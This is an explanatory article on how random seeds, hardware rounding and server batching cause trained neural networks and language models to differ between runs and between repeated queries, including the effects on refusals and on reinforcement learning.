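# How random seeds and hardware nondeterminism affect the behavior and values of trained neural networks

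## What a training run fixes and what it leaves to chance

Random seeds and hardware nondeterminism are two reasons why training the same neural network twice can produce two different models. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and training is the procedure that sets them. Developers specify the data, the architecture (how the parts of the network connect), the objective, the code, and hyperparameters such as the size of each adjustment. Together these make up the training set-up, and a run is one training of a network from start to finish. The set-up does not fully determine a run, because training also uses random numbers and because the chips that do the arithmetic do not always add numbers in the same order.

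The part of training left to chance might cause only small differences in accuracy, or it might have more serious effects. If one run could produce a model that refuses a dangerous request and an otherwise identical run could produce one that complies, a developer would learn little about the second model from safety tests on the first.

### How training works

Suppose the training text for a language model contains the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", an example from *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025). Given the first four words, the network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary as the possible next word. The loss is a number that measures how badly it did, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, "jumps". With a vocabulary of 32,000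 words and no information at all, the probability is 1/32,000 and the loss is about 10.4. At a probability of one half the loss is about 0.7. (Real models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

The software then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. These slopes form the gradient. A training step moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, which *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) pictures as walking downhill in a landscape with a great many dimensions. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would take far too long, so each step uses a small batch of examples:

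$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, g(w_t, B_t)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $B_t$ for the batch, $g$ for the gradient on that batch and $\eta$ for the step size. Current optimizers also adapt the step size for each weight, but the structure is the same. Nothing in the formula itself is random. The final weights are determined by the starting weights $w_0$, the sequence of batches and the exact way the computer evaluates $g$, so chance has to enter through one of those. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so an early difference feeds into every later step.

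Language models are trained in stages. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) calls the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, pretraining. The stages that then make the predictor useful are post-training and, more recently, "mid-training". *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an unusually complete account of one such sequence. The model has 32 billion weights and was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of about 8 million tokens, which took more than 600,000 updates. Midtraining on 100 billion tokens followed, in two parallel runs whose results the team merged, and then a stage on long documents.

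Post-training then had three phases, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) also describes for the previous generation of these models. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still predicts the next token, but on a smaller set of example conversations. Direct preference optimization trains it on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model generates its own answers and a fixed rule scores them.

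The whole sequence took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Pretraining and the stages attached to it took about 47 of those days. Few groups would pay to repeat pretraining at this scale just to see what changes, so studies of repeated pretraining mostly use much smaller models. Post-training is far cheaper to repeat.

### Where chance enters

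*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists most of the sources of nondeterminism below. Reinforcement learning adds another, because the model trains on answers it samples itself.

| Source | What varies | Does a seed repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | The starting values of the weights | Yes |
| Data order | Which examples share a batch, and when the batch comes up | Yes |
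| Data augmentation | Random alterations to examples, such as mirroring an image | Yes |
| Dropout and similar methods | Which parts of the network the software switches off at a given step | Yes |
| Sampled answers in reinforcement learning | The texts that earn or fail to earn a reward | Only if the computed probabilities also repeat |
| Hardware and low-level software | The order or method of the arithmetic | No |

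Most of this randomness serves a purpose. A network needs random starting weights because units that start with identical weights and connections would receive identical updates and stay identical. Shuffling makes each batch a fair sample of the data. The random starting weights affect accuracy even before training begins. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) tested untrained networks on a task with ten categories of image, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, and found that some initializations scored 6% and others 14%.

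In reinforcement learning, the model generates part of its own training data. *WildTrace* (2026) post-trained a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, drawing eight answers to each question at a temperature of 1.0, so that each token was picked with exactly the probability the model gave it. The method then compares each answer's reward with those of the other seven. If all eight earn the same reward, the question contributes nothing to the update. If a model solves a question one time in ten, all eight answers fail with probability $0.9^8$, or about 43%, and the model learns nothing from that question on that pass. The result affects the weights, which then produce the next round of answers. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), the generation of answers ran asynchronously with the learning, so the speed of the machines can affect which version of the weights produces a given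 answer.

Computers usually get their random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, a fixed formula that turns one number into the next. The seed is the number it starts from, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. A toy generator might multiply by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after division by 16. From the seed 7 it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, and from the seed 12 it gives 15, 14, 9, 0. Real generators use much larger numbers, and their output passes most statistical tests for randomness, but they are just as deterministic. Choosing 42 rather than 43 as the seed only changes which of very many sequences the generator produces.

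The seed also determines a language model's starting weights. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild the pretraining of models with 150 million and 1 billion weights, which the Allen Institute had released without their training settings. The researchers recovered the settings from the institute's scripts and then tried different seeds. For each released model, only one of the seeds they tried reproduced all the starting weights exactly. With every other seed, the only weights that matched were those that always start at one.

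### Why the order of a sum matters

Hardware nondeterminism is the one source in the table that no seed controls, and it comes from rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, as a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example with three significant decimal digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but only three digits fit, so the stored result is 1250 and the remaining 3.4 is lost.

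It follows that grouping matters. In the standard 64-bit format, with 1e20 standing for a 1 followed by twenty zeros:

- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Storing 1e20 + 0.1 exactly would take 22 digits, but the format keeps about 16, so in the first line the 0.1 is lost before the subtraction. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first and the 0.1 is kept. In school arithmetic, $(a+b)+c$ always equals $a+(b+c)$, a property called associativity. Floating-point addition is not associative. Thinking Machines also shuffled a list of eight numbers, four values and their negatives, 10,000 times and added it up after each shuffle. The true sum is zero, but the computer produced 102 different answers, all tiny.

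The order of addition matters less when the numbers are less extreme. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding a million ordinary random numbers in two different orders gave totals that differed by less than a trillionth. That test used 64-bit arithmetic, whereas Olmo 3 trained in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Hardware commonly carries long sums at higher precision, but a training run contains an enormous number of sums.

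The order of the additions varies because a GPU splits its work among many cores. If 100 cores each hold one number to add to a shared total, the quickest method to program is an "atomic add", in which each core adds its number when it is ready. The hardware guarantees that every number is included, but the order depends on small delays that differ between executions. Because rounding depends on the order, the same program can return slightly different totals from the same data. A program can instead split the numbers into, say, five groups of twenty and combine the five subtotals in a fixed order, which gives the same rounding every time.

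Atomic adds are mostly a problem in training. According to Thinking Machines, a language model usually produces its output without them, but a common routine for computing gradients uses them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, traces nondeterminism in training mainly to sums in the gradient computation. It describes replacements that give each processor its own buffer and add up the buffers in a fixed order. The laboratory reports that this makes training repeatable to the last bit with little loss of speed.

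Hardware nondeterminism is largely avoidable, but how much avoiding it slows computation depends on the operation. Summers and Dinneen measured a slowdown of about 15% from switching it off in cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural network routines. The small network that Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained took 0.48 seconds with a deterministic addition routine and 0.18 seconds without one. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites a view from the Software Engineering Institute in the United States that people overstate the problem and that careful engineering eliminates it.

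Fixing the seed and using deterministic settings seems to be roughly enough to make a training run repeatable on a single platform, but not across platforms. PyTorch is a widely used software library, and its documentation page *Reproducibility* (2018) does not guarantee identical results across software releases, across platforms, or between a GPU and a CPU, even with identical seeds. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same seed, the same software version and every deterministic option turned on, and the runs still diverged. Chips with different numbers and sizes of compute units divide up a sum differently, so each can produce the same result every time and still differ from the others. The researchers eventually got exact agreement by computing at higher precision than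 the model needed and passing a log of rounding decisions from one machine to the other.

### New seeds, reruns and repeated queries

Experiments on training chance compare models in three ways, and a result from one can be quite misleading as an answer to another.

Changing the seed while keeping the training set-up fixed shows how much the set-up leaves to chance. The seed controls different things in different experiments. Summers and Dinneen give each source of randomness its own seed, so they can, for example, vary initialization over 100 runs while keeping the data order the same. In the post-training runs of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, the seed sets only the shuffling and sampling order of the data, because the starting weights come from a pretrained model. Changing the seed is therefore a much larger intervention in pretraining than in post-training.

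A **same-seed rerun** repeats training with the same set-up and seed, so only hardware and software can make the results differ. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports a controlled test of this kind. The experimenters fixed the initialization and stored the shuffled and augmented data in advance, so that every run used the same examples in the same order. Predictions agreed completely across runs on a CPU, but some disagreement remained on GPUs and similar accelerators. Same-seed reruns provide a baseline for judging the effect of the seed. If they differ from each other as much as runs with new seeds do, the difference can't be attributed to the seed.

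Reproducing a training run bit for bit helps developers find bugs, but it does not show whether the run's result was typical. Additional runs with different seeds help show that.

A finished model can answer the same prompt differently each time, even though its weights no longer change, mainly because chat systems choose their words by random sampling. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites experiments in which repeated runs of one prompt gave different outputs even with fixed seeds and the temperature set to zero, where the system always takes the most probable token. One cause is that most serving software is not batch-invariant, meaning that a model's output for one request can depend on how many other requests the server processes with it.

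Randomness in sampling a model's outputs can look like a difference between training runs. If two models each refuse a certain request half the time, and each is asked once, they will disagree half the time even though their tendencies are identical. Comparing runs therefore requires either enough queries per model to estimate a rate or access to the output probabilities.

### What counts as a value

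"Values" is harder to define than "weights". A workable definition of a model's values is the stable tendencies in what it prefers, refuses, endorses or pursues, as measured by its behavior. A tendency is a rate across many cases, so a single odd answer does not count, and it is stable if it persists across repeated queries and changes of wording. The definition applies whether or not a model cares about anything.

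Researchers measure such tendencies in different ways. *Utility Engineering* (2025) has models choose between pairs of outcomes and checks whether the choices are coherent, meaning that a model that ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C, and that one utility function can account for all the choices. Coherence increases with model size. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) assumes that values are hard to observe directly, so it uses a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values and records the probability that a model assigns to each rating. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) objects to using surveys designed for people, because they presume an agent with coherent preferences about the world, and it is disputed whether a language model is one. It defines AI values as behavioral traits that a model can express in its output, and uses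 another model to label conversations for traits such as honesty or clarity.

Different ways of measuring a model's values can give different results. *STONIC* (2026) compared ratings, choices and generated text, and concluded that results from each support claims about that kind of response, but do not yet support a single value profile for the whole model. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's ratings carry over to its writing. The model first rates which of Schwartz's values its advice to a user should encourage, then writes the advice. Two training runs could therefore produce models that match on a questionnaire but express different values in conversation.

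Models' descriptions of themselves look like the weakest evidence for comparing training runs. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested whether models' statements about themselves predict what they do. Other models' statements about themselves predicted a given model's behavior better than its own did (0.35 against 0.24 on the study's scale), and questions about "capable AI agents in general" worked about as well as questions about the model itself. If models mostly report a generic picture of AI, models from two runs could describe their values the same way but behave differently. Behavioral tests avoid that problem, but they cover only a small fraction of the situations a deployed model will meet, so a finding of "no difference in values" applies only to the cases tested.

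### From weights to behavior to values

Two training runs can differ in their weights, in their behavior, and in anything that deserves to be called a value. If the weights are the same, the behavior and values usually are too, since identical weights on identical software and hardware compute the same function. A difference in weights is much weaker evidence that behavior or values also differ.

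Networks with different weights can compute exactly the same function. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with all their connections, changes the list of weights but none of the outputs. Rounding differences during training can also lead to different weights with nearly the same outputs. Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained one small network 1,000 times to sort 2,708 scientific papers into seven subjects, with identical inputs and a nondeterministic addition routine as the only source of variation. The 1,000 runs produced 1,000 different sets of weights but similar losses. With deterministic arithmetic at the output stage, the networks' outputs differed by about four parts in a million on average. The training was very short, at ten passes over a small dataset, so this result doesn't show that rounding is harmless in general. In other experiments, changing one bit of one starting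 weight has been enough to make networks differ much more.

Behavior can also vary without any pattern that looks like a value. Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Average accuracy was about 94.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points between runs, but results on individual images varied much more. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. Both were correct in 21.83% of runs, close to the 21.97% expected if the two results were independent, so a run that got one image right was no more likely to get the other right.

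If runs differ in this scattered way over which dangerous requests they refuse, the difference in behavior may be serious for someone who sends one of those requests, but it would be odd to say that the runs have different values. If their values did differ, the runs that refuse one dangerous request should also be more likely to refuse others of the same kind, and to keep refusing when the wording changes. Even then, the runs may differ in competence instead, since a model may comply because it failed to recognize the request as dangerous.

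Jordan's near-independence held only when training had run long enough and the test images came from the same source as the training images. When the test images came from a different distribution, runs also differed in their real accuracy. This is what one would expect under underspecification, where a training set-up can produce several models that score equally on its tests but behave differently elsewhere.

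## Why a finished model can answer the same question differently

Most of the variation in a finished model's answers is deliberate and comes from random sampling. At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

Here $y_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. The software then draws the next token at random from these probabilities. Suppose only two tokens matter and their logits are 2 and 1. The first has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and more than 99.99% at 0.1. At temperature zero the software skips the draw and picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. The same prompt should then always produce the same text, but in practice it often doesn't.

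### From server load to a different word

Thread timing, the unpredictable order in which GPU cores finish their parts of a sum, matters only for atomic adds, which text generation normally doesn't use. It is nevertheless the older explanation for why a finished model can answer the same question differently. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) included a version of this explanation, which the AI company Thinking Machines quoted in September 2025 and argued misses the main cause. As a counterexample, the company multiplied the same two large matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, and every result was identical to the last bit.

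In the company's explanation, a server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and runs them through the network together, because this uses the chip much more efficiently. The size of the batch therefore depends on how busy the server is.

Batch size affects the order of addition. Each entry in a matrix product is a long sum. A large batch has enough sums to keep all the cores busy, so each core can compute whole sums. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum into pieces, compute them on different cores and add the subtotals. It may also switch to a different chip instruction, which adds the numbers in a different order. Either change alters the rounding, which shifts the logits slightly.

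Usually the shift has no visible effect. But if the two most likely tokens are almost tied, it can reverse their order, and greedy decoding then picks the other one. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the two texts can diverge from that point.

On this account, the server as a whole is deterministic, because the same requests in the same batches would always get the same answers. But a user can't control the other requests, so to the user the answer varies unpredictably.

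Thinking Machines tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, at temperature zero and generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, after the date of Feynman's birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The company then replaced the relevant routines with batch-invariant ones, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, a standard routine might split a sum over 1,000 earlier positions into four pieces of 250 one time and a different number of pieces the next. The batch-invariant version always splits it into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these routines, all 1,000 completions were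 identical.

So the change in summation order accounted for all of the variation in this test. Besides batch size, the order can also change when servers cut long prompts into chunks or reuse stored computations for prompts that begin the same way. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) checked whether such choices alter the logits in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs that now offer deterministic modes. With Llama 3.1 8B, the logits in vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched to the last bit in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four deterministic configurations they tried produced mismatches of every kind, and in one of them only 193 of 296 comparisons between batch sizes matched. Many of these mismatches are far too small to change a word. The researchers also built a server with a formal proof of determinism, and it passed all 5,488 of their comparisons.

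Some differences that look like hardware noise come from changes in the prompt. The prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so an evaluation that runs past midnight gives the model a different prompt. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that the date change alone could cause up to 37.6% of answers to differ between GPUs. In *Dating the Model* (2026), outputs were identical across runs once the experimenters held the date fixed.

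### How often near-ties flip

Rounding flips a token only when it changes the gap between the two highest logits by more than the size of the gap. Cooper and colleagues measured the gap and how much rounding changed it in three models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The median gap was between 4 and 19 nats, depending on the model. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a gap of 4 nats makes the top token about 55 times as probable as the runner-up. But at about 1% of positions the gap was below 0.1 nats, where the top token is at most about 10% more probable. In the usual 16-bit arithmetic, moving a model to a different type of GPU shifted the gap by a median of 0.063 nats.

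They combined the two measurements in a simple model. If $g$ is the gap, $\Delta$ the shift and $L$ the number of tokens in the answer, then

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\big[P(g < |\Delta|)\big], \qquad P(\text{texts differ}) = 1-(1-p)^L$$

The factor of one half is there because only a shift toward the runner-up can cause a flip. As a rough illustration, a shift of 0.063 nats puts around 0.6% of positions at risk, so $p$ is about 0.3%. Two copies of a 100-token answer would then differ about 26% of the time, and two copies of a 1,000-token answer about 95% of the time. The predictions were too high by a median factor of 1.5, but close enough to suggest that near-ties are the mechanism.

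Yuan and colleagues give an example of such a tie. In one configuration, their model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

However, one small experiment found that batching changed the output values but never changed which one was largest. Yashwanth (2025), in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, multiplied random matrices 10,000 times, both singly and in a batch. A model that assumed independent errors predicted a different largest output in 1.36% of trials, but the errors were correlated. This result is a reason to distrust simple noise models, but it is weak evidence about language models, which make hundreds or thousands of choices in a row.

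### How far accuracy and length move

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Results varied most in a 7-billion-weight reasoning model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. On AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across configurations. The length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

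The 9-point variation in accuracy amounts to fewer than three problems, because AIME 2024 has only 30. On the 500-problem MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point, even though more than 90% of its answers diverged at some point. Most of these divergences must have left the final answer unchanged or canceled out across the whole set. Models that don't write out long reasoning varied less. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, had a standard deviation of 1.7 points in accuracy and about 210 tokens in answer length on AIME. With 32-bit arithmetic, only 2.2% of the reasoning model's MATH500 answers diverged, but full 32-bit computation roughly doubles memory use and running time.

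An earlier paper, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024), tested commercial services as users encounter them. Five models each did eight multiple-choice tasks ten times, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by as much as 15 points between the best and worst runs. The wording varied much more than the chosen option. On a logic task, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 99.6% of questions, but its text was identical in all ten for only 36.8%. On college mathematics, it chose the same option every time for half the questions, and its text was never identical across all ten runs. These models are now old, and the rules for extracting the chosen option were partly hard-coded, so some of the apparent changes in option may be parsing errors. When the researchers ran Llama 3 8B on their own GPUs without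 the usual serving optimizations, its output was deterministic, which fits the server load explanation better than the thread timing one.

### Other chips and other kinds of model

Batch-invariant routines solve the problem only when every run uses the same type of chip. As in training, different GPUs divide up sums differently, and the matrix units in successive generations round differently. Cooper and colleagues compared the A100, L40S and H100, from three generations, on four benchmarks. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPUs, with a median of about 85%. Repeated runs on the same GPU varied much less, with at most about a quarter of the paired answers differing.

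Their solution does the sums in 32-bit arithmetic, in an order that depends only on the dimensions of the matrices and not on the chip. This removed all differences between GPUs in 11 of 12 tests. In the remaining test, one problem out of more than a thousand still differed because of an exact tie at a single token, but its final answer was the same on all three GPUs.

Image generators have the same weakness. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) fixed the prompt and seed for six models and compared images generated singly with images generated in batches. Repeating a run exactly always gave an identical image, but batching changed nearly all the images. The exception was HiDream-O1, which batching did not affect at two of the three precisions tested. For one model, they also varied the other prompts in the batch and the target prompt's position. Neither changed the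 image as long as the batch size stayed the same, which again is what the server-load account predicts. Changing the GPU altered that model's images about as much as batching did.

Conde and colleagues judged most of the changed images to be different but equally valid, though some were clearly worse. One model drew a scoreboard correctly when it generated the image alone, but drew wrong or corrupted digits when it generated the image in a batch. In another case, a pattern of diagonal stripes became a crosshatch.

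### The price of identical answers

Estimates of how much deterministic output slows a model vary widely. In the Thinking Machines test, an 8-billion-weight model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one routine. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which only one of eleven requests needed deterministic output, but the server had to run the whole batch through the slower routines, and throughput fell by 56%. *EigenAI* (2026) reports a latency increase of only about 1.8%.

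The slowdown from making inference deterministic seems to be shrinking. *CoRun* (2026) uses padding to keep the dimensions of each computation constant, so it can use fast standard routines, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference. The server that Qin and colleagues built generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but is still slower than ordinary nondeterministic serving. They also note that DeepSeek-V4's developers put batch-invariant routines into the model's training software.

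### When the noise feeds back into training

Reinforcement learning usually involves two programs that hold the same weights. An inference engine, built for speed, generates the answers, and a training engine uses the rewards to update the weights. The two engines do the arithmetic differently, so they assign different probabilities to the same token, although the standard update assumes the probabilities match. As a result, the model in effect learns from text that a slightly different model wrote.

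The average discrepancy is tiny, but it is large for a few tokens. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. The inference engine generated "The problem states that there exist real numbers". In place of "that", the training engine gave the highest probability, about 56%, to a colon and a line break.

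To test whether this matters, the researchers built an inference engine that matches the training engine to the last bit. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model twice, once with this engine and once with standard software, keeping the rest of the set-up the same. The standard run improved at first, but after step 280 its reward on held-out problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The matched run kept improving and reached 0.534. A smaller test suggests why. In the first ten steps of training on school mathematics, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction given the reward, compared with none when the engines matched.

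Thinking Machines had seen much the same thing on another model. Reward collapsed partway through training, but when the two engines agreed exactly, training went smoothly. It also went smoothly with a standard statistical correction called importance weighting. If $p$ is the training engine's probability for a token and $q$ the inference engine's, the correction multiplies that token's contribution to the update by

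$$k = \frac{p}{q}$$

A token with $p = 0.30$ and $q = 0.20$ gets a weight of 1.5, but a token with $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.001$ gets a weight of 500 and can dominate the update. Practitioners therefore cap the weights, which introduces some bias.

Extreme ratios are especially common in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this selection is all-or-nothing, so a tiny rounding difference can activate a different sub-network in one layer and affect all later layers. They propose a cap of $1 + \lambda(1-p)$, where $\lambda$ is an adjustable constant. The cap is stricter for tokens the model is confident about.

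Rounding is only part of the mismatch, because many systems let the inference engine keep generating with old weights while training moves on. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two parts exactly. Writing $\theta$ for the current weights and $\theta_{\text{old}}$ for the ones the inference engine still holds, the total discrepancy for a token is

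$$\log p_\theta - \log q = \underbrace{(\log p_\theta - \log p_{\theta_{\text{old}}})}_{\text{outdated weights}} + \underbrace{(\log p_{\theta_{\text{old}}} - \log q)}_{\text{arithmetic}}$$

The arithmetic part of the gap stayed roughly constant during training. The part from outdated weights can compound, because a biased update widens the gap, which then biases the next update.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on number puzzles for 40 steps. Accuracy was 46.5% with ordinary training, 26.4% with a coarse 8-bit inference engine and no correction, and 0.2% with an engine that kept the initial weights throughout. The researchers also measured how far each trained model's probabilities had moved from those of ordinary training, using the distance between two ordinary runs as the unit. The uncorrected 8-bit run was 12.7 units away, while the run corrected with importance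 weighting was 0.74 units away. This suggests that a good correction can reduce the arithmetic mismatch to the level of normal variation between runs, at least over a short period of training.

### Flipped answers and stable dispositions

When a model with fixed weights writes "New York City" instead of "Queens, New York", its dispositions have not changed. The same is usually true when the changed token matters more. Suppose a model's reply to a borderline request starts with a refusal with probability 50.1%, and a change in batch size lowers this to 49.9%. Under greedy decoding (temperature zero), which always picks the most likely token, the model goes from always refusing to never refusing. At a temperature of 1, its refusal rate falls by only 0.2 percentage points. In both cases, the model's underlying disposition is still a nearly even split between refusing and not refusing.

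Such flips do seem to occur on safety questions. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that Qwen 2.5 7B reproduced its text exactly at temperature zero for only 17.6% of prompts, and counts 81 changes between refusing and complying. At least nine of these were errors by the model that judged the answers, so the real number is lower. The server set-up can affect whether a model refuses, and *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) describes a direct way to check this by running the same prompts through standard and batch-invariant software on the same GPU.

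Rounding noise should be much less likely to flip a firm refusal. *Beyond Reproducibility* reports that this noise significantly affects token probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and has a negligible effect on those near 0 or 1. However, a long answer contains many tokens, and an early change in wording could lead a reasoning model to a different conclusion even if it was never close to evenly split between the two. A flip that gives someone dangerous instructions can also do harm even though the model's underlying tendency is unchanged.

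Single answers at temperature zero are a poor way to compare training runs. The same weights can produce different text for most problems on two types of GPU, so different text from two runs is not evidence that the runs differ. Comparisons should also run both models on the same hardware and software.

Reinforcement learning is the exception because the noise there changes the weights, so it could in principle change a model's values too. The experiments on mismatch measured reward and accuracy, mostly in mathematics. They show that arithmetic differences can ruin a training run, but not whether those differences ever change the values a model learns in a successful run.

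## How rounding errors and single-bit changes alter training

Rounding errors are tiny compared with the other random influences on training, and Summers and Dinneen tested whether they also matter less. They used a small 14-layer network that sorts photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into ten categories. For each source of randomness, they trained 100 networks, varying only that source. To isolate hardware noise, they fixed every seed and left Nvidia's cuDNN library in its ordinary nondeterministic mode. Each network trained for 500 epochs, or passes through the 50,000 training images, and then classified 10,000 new images with about 90% accuracy.

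| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Images on which two networks disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Hardware noise (cuDNN) | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these together | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Hardware noise alone made pairs of networks disagree almost as often as completely new starting weights did, even though the noise changed the output of a single operation by only 0.003% in one test. Combining the sources of variation barely increased the disagreement. Pairs of training runs for a small language model similarly predicted a different next word about 17% of the time, whichever source varied.

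The disagreement rate is close to the error rate, which was about 10%. Jordan proves that the two rates are equal when a set of runs is calibrated, meaning that if 90% of runs label a group of images "cat" and 10% label them "dog", then 90% of those images really are cats. Two runs disagree on such an image with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. A single run is wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, which is also 18%. Independent runs of a network with 90% accuracy should therefore disagree on roughly 10% of images. On ImageNet, a larger image dataset, the two rates are further apart, at 20.7% disagreement and 28.1% error.

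### A change of one bit

The last row of the table comes from an experiment to find the smallest change that has the full effect. Summers and Dinneen trained a network deterministically, then trained it again with everything the same except one weight in the first layer, which they changed to the next number the computer can store. Such a step could change a weight from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

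After one epoch, the two networks' accuracies were 25.74% and 25.56%. After two they were 33.45% and 31.12%, and after three 41.27% and 30.85%. The gap then closed, and the networks finished at 90.0% and 90.12%, though they still differed from each other. Across 100 runs that each changed a different bit, pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of the test images.

A rough calculation shows how training can magnify such a small difference. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference between the weights of two runs that see the same batches. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, start from the approximation

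$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the difference unchanged, and $H_t$ is the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. Along a single direction with curvature $h$, each step multiplies the difference by $1 - \eta h$. With a step size of 0.1, the factor is 0.5 where the loss curves upward with $h = 5$, so the difference shrinks. Where the loss curves downward with $h = -0.6$, the factor is 1.06 and the difference grows. At 6% growth per step, a difference would become nearly 30 million times as large over the three epochs, or about 294 steps, of the experiment above. However, Kwok and colleagues measured the distance between their networks and found that it did not grow exponentially, so the approximation explains why differences can grow but not how fast.

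Linear models are the exception because their loss is convex, so training with a suitable step size always leads to the minimum. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in a set of linear models, all of them gave the same label to every test image. Adding one hidden layer brought the instability back. With a fully connected hidden layer, a one-bit change led to 23.4% disagreement, compared with 24.9% when all sources of randomness varied.

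This sensitivity to single-bit changes explains why all sources of noise have such similar effects. A source of noise can only affect the final network by changing some weight, and the smallest possible change is one bit. If changing one bit at the start produces 10.6% disagreement, any source that acts from the start should produce at least that much. Larger disturbances add little, because two runs that start one bit apart already differ about as much as two runs with different seeds.

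The one-bit change sometimes caused less disagreement than all sources together. On MNIST, an easy dataset of handwritten digits, the figures were 0.30% and 0.56%. The length of training also matters. Jordan repeated the experiment by multiplying one random weight by 1.001. After short training runs, the networks disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5% of test images, compared with about 8.5% for different seeds. After 128 epochs, the figures were 5.14% and 5.19%. Changing only the first batch, or only the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect.

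Summers and Dinneen also looked for ways to make training less sensitive. Other optimizers, other learning rates and limits on the size of the gradient didn't help. Averaging the outputs of several networks reduced disagreement, and two such averages, each over ten networks, disagreed on only 2.9% of images. Wider networks disagreed less too, but they were also more accurate, so the width itself may not be the cause.

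### When a small change matters most

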